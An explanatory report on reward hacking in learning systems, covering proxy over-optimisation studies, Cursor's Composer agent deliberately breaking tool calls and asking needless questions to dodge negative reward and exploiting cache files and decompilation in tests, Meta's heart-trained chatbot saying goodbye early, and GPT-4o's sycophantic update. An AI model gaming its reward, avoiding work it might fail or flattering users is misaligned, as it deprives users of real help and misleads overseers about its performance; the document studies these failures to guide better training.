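The experiments tested the penalties in five environments. In the fifth, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. Each number is the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

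| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the base policy did. The last two columns differ both in whether the penalty compares situations as well as actions and in whether it uses $\chi^2$ or KL. For glucose, almost all of the improvement comes from comparing situations as well as actions, since a KL penalty that did so reached −48.9. For tomato watering, the choice of $\chi^2$ over KL clearly mattered,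 since a KL penalty on situations and actions reached only 6.86. For the chatbot, which gives single replies, penalties on actions and on situations are equivalent, and the difference between $\chi^2$ and KL is smaller than the variation between runs.

An operator would have trouble copying the method. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which can only be chosen using the true reward, and the formula for $\lambda$ needs $r$, which also depends on the true reward. Operators also let a system learn in use because they expect the old policy to go out of date, but the penalty keeps the system close to that policy. If they replace the base policy each week with the previous week's version, the guarantee covers each weekly step but not the total drift.

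### More capable learners and sudden drops

Two experimental papers from 2022 measured how the damage grows. Pan and colleagues varied the learner's ability, testing their nine faulty rewards in simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, and in the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and compared the proxy score with the true one.

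For five of the nine proxy rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. The kind of fault seems to have mattered. The true reward fell for only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, but for three of the four that used a poor stand-in or left out a goal, and for the single proxy with too narrow a scope. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the results fit the idea that wrong weights are less likely to do harm because they leave every goal in the formula.

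In four of the five harmful cases, the true objective dropped abruptly, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic simulation, the learner controlled cars joining a highway and was rewarded for raising the average speed of all vehicles instead of reducing the average commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop at the end of the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed by keeping the highway clear, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. An observer could not have predicted this change from the results for smaller networks.

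Changes other than larger networks also lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, the true reward rose and then fell as training went on. In traffic, finer control of the accelerator lowered the true reward but barely changed the proxy. The pandemic learner's true reward fell slightly when more testing gave it better information about infections.

To check whether their proxies were simply bad, Pan and colleagues also compared the proxy and true scores across 30 runs, early in training and again when the proxy score peaked. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive at both times, though lower at the second. A falling correlation is therefore a warning sign, but a proxy can be unsafe to optimize even when the correlation is strongly positive.

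The glucose result depends on an unusual choice of true objective. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was based on what the patient paid for insulin ($0.32 a unit) and emergency visits ($1,350 each). Larger networks kept patients safer but spent more on insulin than they saved on emergency visits. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy biased towards saving money. Both choices are defensible, and behavior that counts as hacking under one may be good treatment under the other.

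Because the drops came without warning, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting them directly. Their detectors compare a policy with a trusted one of moderate quality and flag it if its actions differ too much. They tested three simple detectors on five sets of 10 to 23 policies. Each detector's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector that did best on the pandemic policies scored 88.1% on them but only 57.1% on one of the traffic sets, and the other two each scored below 60% on at least one set, so an operator would not know in advance which detector to trust.

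### Over-optimised reward models

The second paper from that year is about chatbots. Developers often can't write a formula for a good answer, so they train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, and use its score as the reward. Measuring how far this can go wrong requires human judgments of a great many answers, which are expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its score as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model.

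They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. The true score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising, as in the example with A, B and C. The curves were regular enough to describe with short formulas. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

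$\alpha$ sets how fast the score climbs at the start, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it bends downwards. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimise against them for longer.

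Gao and colleagues use an existing taxonomy of four ways for a proxy to go wrong, and they explain their curves mainly by two of them. One is random error. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then only a fixed share of any apparent gain is real:

$$\frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

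If the true value and the noise in the proxy have equal variances, half the gain in the proxy is real. The true value still rises whenever the proxy does, so noise of this kind cannot explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length has stopped helping. The taxonomy also covers features that accompany quality without causing it, which would look much like random error in these experiments. Its remaining category is active manipulation of the proxy, for which Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak.

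Gao and colleagues report two unexpected findings. First, a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The true score peaked after both policies had moved almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was also similar. This is at odds with Pan and colleagues' results for larger networks, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Second, the KL penalty did no more than stopping early. It changed how far the policy moved, but did not improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues did find some benefit from the penalty.

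Live systems have one apparent advantage, because they keep receiving fresh feedback. Suppose developers retrain the reward model $k$ times along the way, so that each round covers only a distance of $d/k$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than before. Retraining therefore repairs some of the damage from unfamiliar answers, though not the loss to random noise. The calculation assumes that each new batch of labels is correct. If users' reactions are themselves a poor guide to the operator's goal, fresh reactions bring the same fault back every time.

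### What work since 2025 has changed

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

A proof for a simplified model of the problem shows that no method of using the data can beat this rate, and that a suitable method reaches it. In experiments with a judge of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A policy should therefore move further from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. If the constants are ignored, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise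 the ceiling on the gain by only about 9%.

Feedback from millions of users thus protects a service less than its operator may think. But the proof assumes that the developers picked the comparisons without knowing which answers were good. An online learner collects feedback on whatever its current policy favours, so the limit may not apply exactly.

Other recent work confirms the older findings for language models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, put models through four games with built-in loopholes, including a faulty metric and a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results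 directly into a program. Pan and colleagues' simulators are also still in use, including in experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to study which habits training spreads, including habits that nobody rewarded. The equation relates the change in a trait's average to how the trait varies with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. A toy experiment kept the reward function fixed and changed only how a trait correlated with good actions. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and died out when it was negative, even though the trait was not part of the reward function.

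The same reasoning explains why the true value rises and then falls in the example with A, B and C. Suppose a simple learner makes each behaviour more or less likely in proportion to how far that behaviour's proxy reward is above or below the current average. The average true value then changes at a rate equal to the *covariance* of proxy and true value, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. The covariance is 0.24 under the old policy, so the average true value rises at first. Once C reaches about 1.3% of choices, the covariance becomes negative, and each later update lowers the average true value.

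In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a general framework of this kind, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. They are particularly interested in *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on the answer. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. The CoastRunners learner hacked its reward but had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by leaving a loophole alone only because it expects to be caught. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

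Direct evidence on reward-seeking is still mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that it increased over one OpenAI training run, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the same increase in the open model Olmo 3. Reward-seeking is hardly a concern for a learner that only adds and removes servers, but it could matter for a coding assistant or chatbot that learns from many kinds of users and tasks.

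### Five predictions for live systems

All the measurements above come from simulators, games or training runs in which the researchers could see both the proxy reward and the true objective. They suggest five things to look for in systems that learn from real users.

1. Harder optimisation or a more capable learner widens the gap between proxy and truth, sometimes abruptly. This prediction rests on experiments. The evidence on harder optimisation is consistent, with both Pan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues finding an early rise followed by a fall. The evidence on capability is divided, since larger language models did not over-optimise more. Abrupt drops occurred in Pan and colleagues' simulators, while Gao and colleagues' curves were smooth. A live learner has no final training step, so good results in its first months say little about where it will end up.

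2. Whatever the reward omits is sacrificed. There is a theorem behind this one. As Skalse and colleagues recount, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that a proxy which ignores some of the things people value can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. Their proof assumes that each further unit of a good thing is worth less than the last and costs more of the others. Without such a trade-off, the omission may do no harm. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards it for only two. The proxy is unhackable, because the robot never gains by cleaning less. Rider cancellations and driver ratings at Lyft improved although neither was in the reward, probably because better matches helped with both. The prediction should therefore hold where the omitted goal competes with a rewarded one, as political cost did in the pandemic simulator.

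3. A signal that tracked success under the old policy can stop tracking it under the new one. The example with A, B and C is already enough to prove that this can happen. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem limits the harm for policies that stay close to the old one, and their experiments produced the breakdown in all five environments. For an operator, it means that a correlation calculated from last year's logs is evidence about last year's policy.

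4. Errors in measuring the reward are exploited. Theory and experiment both support this, but only for some errors. By Gao and colleagues' calculation, independent noise wastes part of the gain without reversing it. The dangerous errors are those that the learner can bring about by its own actions. With the sprinkler available, the tomato robot's true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid players found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could collect the reward for surviving without shooting. A live system's logs may contain many errors that depend on what the system does, such as a slow request that goes unrecorded because the user gave up.

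5. Human ratings reward what looks good to the rater. This has the least behind it so far. Gao and colleagues could not test it, because their judge's score was the truth by definition, and they name this as the main limitation of their work. They do cite a simulated robot hand that learned from people's ratings to look as if it was grasping a ball. Skalse and colleagues add how it did so, by placing itself between the camera and the ball. The logic is simple enough, since a learner trained on ratings can only learn what raters are able to see. How often it leads to harm depends on how much of the result users can check for themselves.

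## Errors in what is logged: discarded, missing and delayed feedback

A sound reward formula can still reinforce the wrong behaviour if the log it is computed from has gaps. Cursor, which makes the Tab completion model, has published two cases of reward hacking from a second product that learns from its users. In both, the model increased its reward by acting in ways that left nothing to score.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

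Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out tasks that users describe in plain language. It does this through *tool calls*, which are instructions in a fixed format that the editor executes. Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated coding tasks, but also on live use, as Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026. They say the company does this because a simulator can imitate a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer.

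Each cycle starts in the editor, where software turns users' behaviour into signals. Cursor collects these signals over billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction with the current version, converts them into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. It then runs the updated model through several test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, and its users supply the data for the next cycle. One cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so.

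Live training can only improve a model that is already good. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides infrastructure for the training, adds that a simulator can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, whereas a live request produces only one. With nothing to compare it to, a poor result may mean either a poor attempt or a hard task.

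In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, live training made the agent's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and latency by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say which of these measures were used to calculate the reward. If the first two were, their improvement mainly shows that the learner scored better on the reward it was trained to maximize, as with Tab.

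### Broken tool calls

Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, such as calls to a tool that does not exist. Its model Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it would then never receive a negative reward.

Cursor has not published the rewards, but simple numbers show the incentive. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. With a chance of success $p$, a real attempt earns on average

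$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

At a 30% chance of success, the expected reward for an attempt is −0.4. A discarded attempt counts as 0, so breaking the call scores 0.4 higher, and it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Tab's reward formula also gives 0 for showing nothing, but Cursor chose that value deliberately. A programmer who is typing is happy to see no suggestion when the model is unsure, whereas a Composer user has asked for help and doesn't get it when the call is broken.

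A learner can come to prefer an action that never earns a reward. A discarded example causes no update, so nothing directly reinforces the broken call. But probabilities must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely when real attempts become less likely. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a real attempt 98% of the time and breaks the call 2% of the time. If the penalty for a failed attempt lowers the first figure to 97%, the second rises to 3%. Successful attempts have the opposite effect, but at a 30% success rate there are more than two failures for each success. Because the broken calls never cause a correction, their share keeps growing.

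Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, used the same mechanism to improve language models' performance on mathematics problems. They penalised wrong answers and left correct answers out of the updates. Correct answers still became more common, because each penalty moved probability towards alternatives that were already likely under the model. One model reached 94.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 93.9% for a common method that also rewards correct answers. In Composer's case, the outputs left unscored were the broken calls rather than the correct answers.

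The incentive can be even stronger than in the simple calculation. Many training methods first subtract an average reward, so they reinforce only better-than-average results. A discarded example then has the same effect as an average result. If Composer succeeded on 70% of all tasks, training would favor breaking the call on any task where its chance of success was below 70%. A simulator can avoid most of this by comparing attempts at the same task, since the average on a hard task is low. Live training has only one attempt per request, which may help explain why the exploit appeared there, although Jackson and colleagues do not discuss this.

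Cursor fixed the fault by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets the same penalty as a failure, a real attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success. A milder penalty might not have been enough. At −0.2, breaking the call would still have the higher expected reward on tasks with a chance of success below 40%.

The penalty also has to affect the right action. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that one failed tool call among hundreds has little effect on the reward for a whole session. For that later version, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and then trained the model to respond the same way without the hint.

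### Discarding answers that run too long

Other developers have run controlled comparisons on a similar problem in language model training, where the software cuts off any answer that exceeds a length limit. Many developers discard these answers because the model might have reached the right result with more space. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) warns that penalising them adds noise to the training. But discarding them lets a model avoid a penalty by running over the limit.

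*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several ways of handling cut-off answers. With one method of discarding them, accuracy kept rising among the answers that finished but fell across all answers, so the decline was not visible in the examples that remained in training. Penalising the cut-off answers made the model use tokens more efficiently and allowed it to keep improving in later stages.

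*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding models. The more cut-off answers the training discarded, the faster the outputs lengthened towards the limit. When it discarded all of them, performance rose quickly and then declined. The best results came from discarding cut-off answers only if they met certain conditions, such as not being repetitive.

Discarding overlong attempts is therefore not always a mistake. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, it worked better than penalising them in the earlier stages of training, but worse once the limit had reached 32,000 tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, describes a training run in which so many good answers reached the limit that discarding them removed most of each batch. Learning stopped, and the usual measure of training error did not show why. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor keeps overlong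 attempts in its simulated training because discarding them showed no benefit in small trials.

### Questions instead of edits

Composer's second exploit involved the part of its reward that depends on its edits. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a suitable reward would switch to favouring an edit when the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues report that in their formula "the incentive never reverses".

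They do not publish the formula, but a component that only subtracts points for bad edits would have this effect. If a bad edit scores -1 and a good one scores 0, an edit with a chance $p$ of being good scores $-(1-p)$ on average. Asking a question scores 0, which is better unless the edit is certain to be good. Subtracting 0.3 for each question would make editing the better choice whenever $p$ was above 70%.

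Cursor noticed the behaviour through monitoring, which included the percentage of edits over time, and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues write that editing would have fallen steeply without the change.

An exploit like this can also raise the success rate of the edits Composer still makes. Suppose users make 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 hard. They keep 90% of Composer's edits on the easy requests and 30% on the hard ones, for a total of 66 edits, or 66%. If Composer responds to every hard request with questions and never makes the edits, users keep 54 of 60 edits, or 90%. The success rate rises by 24 percentage points, but users get 12 fewer useful edits.

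Cursor's 2.28% improvement in edits kept is therefore hard to interpret without the editing rate from the same A/B test, which Jackson and colleagues do not report. The fall in dissatisfied messages is somewhat reassuring, because people who wanted code would probably complain if they got needless questions instead.

### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, developed a general model of such faults. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the learner receives an observed reward

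$$\hat R(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ describes what happens to the reward on its way to the learner. In a sound state, it changes nothing. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. In that state, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends this approach to rewards that the learner does not receive at all. A supervisor who leaves the room stops giving rewards, but the task and the rewards the supervisor would have given stay the same. When a learner can never observe the result of an action, the safe course is to assume the worst. Cursor's fix for broken calls works in much the same way. But assuming the worst can also cause errors, as with the completion tool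 that records a rejection after ten seconds.

Even a more capable learner cannot determine from observed rewards alone which ones are false. Everitt and colleagues proved this by pairing each possible world with a mirror image. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a true reward of $r$ in one world is $1-r$ in the other. The corruption also differs, so that the learner observes the same rewards in both. Any policy that does well in one world does equally badly in the other. From these rewards, the robot cannot determine whether the shower reading is false or whether the shower is the best place to be and its readings elsewhere are wrong.

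Extra evidence can solve this problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check an inflated reading against. If it can learn about the shower from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen, it can compare the answers. Everitt and colleagues show that if at most $q$ sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than $2q$ sources gives the true reward, so three sources are enough when one is corrupt. A single source also works if it is known not to be corrupt.

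For a coding agent, the sources could be the user's next message, whether the code survives, and an engineer's occasional careful review. They help only if they fail independently. When Cursor discarded an example, any other signals stored with it would have been lost too. Everitt and colleagues also limit the result to faults that depend on where the learner is when it receives the evidence, such as a broken sensor. Evaluators who consistently misjudge the same thing would outvote a correct source.

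Where there is no other source, they suggest picking at random among the options that score above some threshold, instead of always taking the best-scoring one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a learner that maximises the observed reward can lose almost everything. Random picking would help less with Composer, because Composer could break a tool call on any task.

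The corruption model covers both a learner that exploits a faulty measurement and one that alters the measurement. Composer exploited a faulty measurement. Cursor's rule for discarding examples worked as written, but Composer learned behaviour that the rule handled badly. Altering the measurement would mean, for example, changing the editor code that records users' reactions. Everitt and colleagues call it *wireheading* when a learner takes over its own reward channel. The shower robot falls somewhere between the two cases, because it damages its sensor just by standing in the wrong place.

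The distinction matters for repairs because correcting the rule removed the reason to break tool calls, but a learner that can alter the measurement could also alter a corrected measurement. The operator would have to put the measurement out of the learner's reach.

### Feedback that arrives late

Logged feedback can also be complete and accurate but arrive too slowly. In SWIM, the simulated web application, a new server takes time to boot, whereas turning down the dimmer reduces latency at once. Feit and colleagues note that the learner might therefore favour the dimmer.

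Whether it does depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose turning down the dimmer improves the reward by 0.8 per step, starting now, and a new server improves it by 1 per step after a delay of three steps. Ignoring what the server costs while it boots, the discounted totals over a long busy period are

$$\frac{0.8}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the dimmer is worth 80 and the server about 97. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the dimmer is worth 8 and the server about 7.3, so the learner chooses the smaller improvement. An operator who cares about the whole busy period would disagree, even though every measurement and every weight in the formula is correct.

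SWIM's learner can at least observe whether a server is booting, so it has the information to connect the later improvement with the earlier action. The episode in which it turned the dimmer down to zero is not clear evidence of a bias towards quick results, because Feit and colleagues found that running costs were the deciding factor against adding a server.

Feedback on Composer can arrive after the model has changed. Users currently respond to a suggested edit within about an hour, which fits into a five-hour cycle. If a design flaw is found after 30 days, 144 cycles have passed and Cursor has already replaced the model that produced it. On-policy training cannot easily use feedback on an old model. A short cycle therefore favours quick reactions, even where slower feedback would be a better measure of code quality.

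Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cassano says in the Sequoia Capital interview that Cursor is shortening its cycle for now and will later have to lengthen it again.

### Do users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any step from data collection to the reward calculation. But they expect users to expose cheating that a simulator would reward, so that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

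The argument explicitly depends on the condition "If our reward truly captures what users want". If the reward did capture this, raising it would always help users and the model could not hack it. Both of Composer's exploits occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Users who get a bad result may react in a way that leads engineers to the fault, even if the reward doesn't reflect it. This requires users to notice the problem and their reaction to reach someone who investigates. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the training process had discarded those examples. With the clarifying questions, the reward continued to reinforce the behaviour until Cursor detected it through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues do not credit user complaints with exposing either exploit, and they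 can report only the hacks that Cursor found.

Cursor's simulated training shows that engineers can catch cheating without live users. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor was monitoring for such habits and added rewards to correct them when needed.

Composer 2.5 found more elaborate shortcuts in some training tasks where it had to rebuild a feature that a program used to have and its reward came from automated tests. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both shortcuts with automated monitoring tools.

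Jackson and colleagues say that scores alone would not have revealed these shortcuts. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain gives an example of how much of a score can depend on shortcuts. SWE-bench Pro tests models on real bugs whose fixes are already public. When Cursor removed the projects' history and restricted internet access, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

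Live use removes some of these opportunities. When a programmer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted original for the model to find. Cassano also says that the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks that work only there. But Composer's two live exploits did not need a hidden answer. They kept failures out of the reward, which a model can do wherever missing feedback lowers its reward less than a bad result does.

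## When the reward is the user's approval

A chatbot that learns from user ratings, such as hearts and thumbs, has a different problem from Composer's. The system receives and records each rating correctly, but the rating measures only whether the user liked the reply, and people can like a reply that is wrong, evasive or bad for them. Of the five predictions for live systems, the one about human ratings had the least evidence, but two commercial chatbots and a set of experiments with simulated users now provide some.

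### Meta's training on heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to attach an emoji, such as a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to earn more hearts. The researchers wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, plentiful and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Each extra 10 percentage points in a user's first-day rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

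Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so hearts are plentiful only because Meta has so many users, and the lack of one is hardly evidence of a bad reply. The team built a dataset of a million logged replies, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. When the reward model compared a reply that had a heart with one that didn't, it scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

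A larger model was then trained with three reward models at once. Two, for helpfulness and safety, were based on paid annotators' judgments and always had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third predicted hearts, and its weight was set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to produce three versions of the chatbot. Meta tested the versions on randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
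|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, 28% more hearts means about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The margins of error are wide, so the true gain could be anywhere from 1% to 19% for the lighter weight and from 19% to 37% for the heavier one.

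Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lighter weight and 16% at the heavier one. Scores of this kind have no natural zero, so the percentages mean little, but helpfulness clearly fell more at the heavier weight. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights.

These results fit the predictions about over-optimisation and broken correlations. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but helpfulness fell as training optimised more strongly for hearts, even though the weight on helpfulness stayed the same. Safety conflicted with hearts from the start, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. The prediction about omitted goals is harder to test here, since helpfulness and safety were both in the reward. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, but the published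 results include no measure of accuracy.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned this correlation even though saying goodbye doesn't make a chat pleasant, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye early. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the heavier weight said goodbye in reply after reply.

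Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only for the version with the heavier weight, but it appears from their figures to have begun at the lighter weight. The share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled at the lighter weight, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In a sample conversation, the lighter-weight version answers the user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting.

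The farewells probably contributed little to the extra hearts. Even if saying "bye" really doubled the chance of a heart, the increase in its frequency from 0.72% to 2.8% would account for only about 2 of the 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Most of the rest probably came from tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though they were no longer than before, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may prefer a warmer chatbot, in which case part of the gain was a real improvement rather than an exploit, but the heart count alone isn't enough to tell how much.

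### What the 0.95 correlation measured

Before training on the heart predictions, Han and colleagues checked them against how real users behaved. They scored ten earlier chatbot models on the same 10,000 prompts, compared each model's average score with the change in hearts when users tried it, and found a correlation of 0.95. They conclude that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to decide whether to release a new model.

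However, none of the ten models had been trained on that prediction. Their replies differed for other reasons, so they had no particular tendency to produce replies that the reward model overrates. Training on the prediction encourages such replies. As in the example with behaviours A, B and C, an operator who starts rewarding the score can no longer rely on the old correlation.

The three versions in the live test allow a rough check of the reward model. The average predicted score rose by 18% at the lighter weight and 33% at the heavier one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both gains in hearts were smaller than predicted, as over-optimisation would suggest, but the margins of error include the predicted figures. On this evidence, the reward model still predicted hearts fairly well. However, hearts became a less reliable sign of a good conversation, and the 0.95 could not have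 tested this because it compares predicted hearts with actual hearts.

A later Meta project was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user writes again within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a character's final answer and not to the clarifying questions before it, so a model of thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The team used two of the predictions to help select training examples and kept annotators' preferences as the main reward.

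Version 12 still showed signs of over-optimisation. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On chats from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, average engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Engagement was Meta's stated goal for this product, so version 12 is a live example of the proxy rising while the operator's own measure of success fell.

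### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

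OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals with different weights, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also made other changes, including to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

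Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.12 points towards flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.18 points with any one change and by 0.06 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06, and training begins to favour it.

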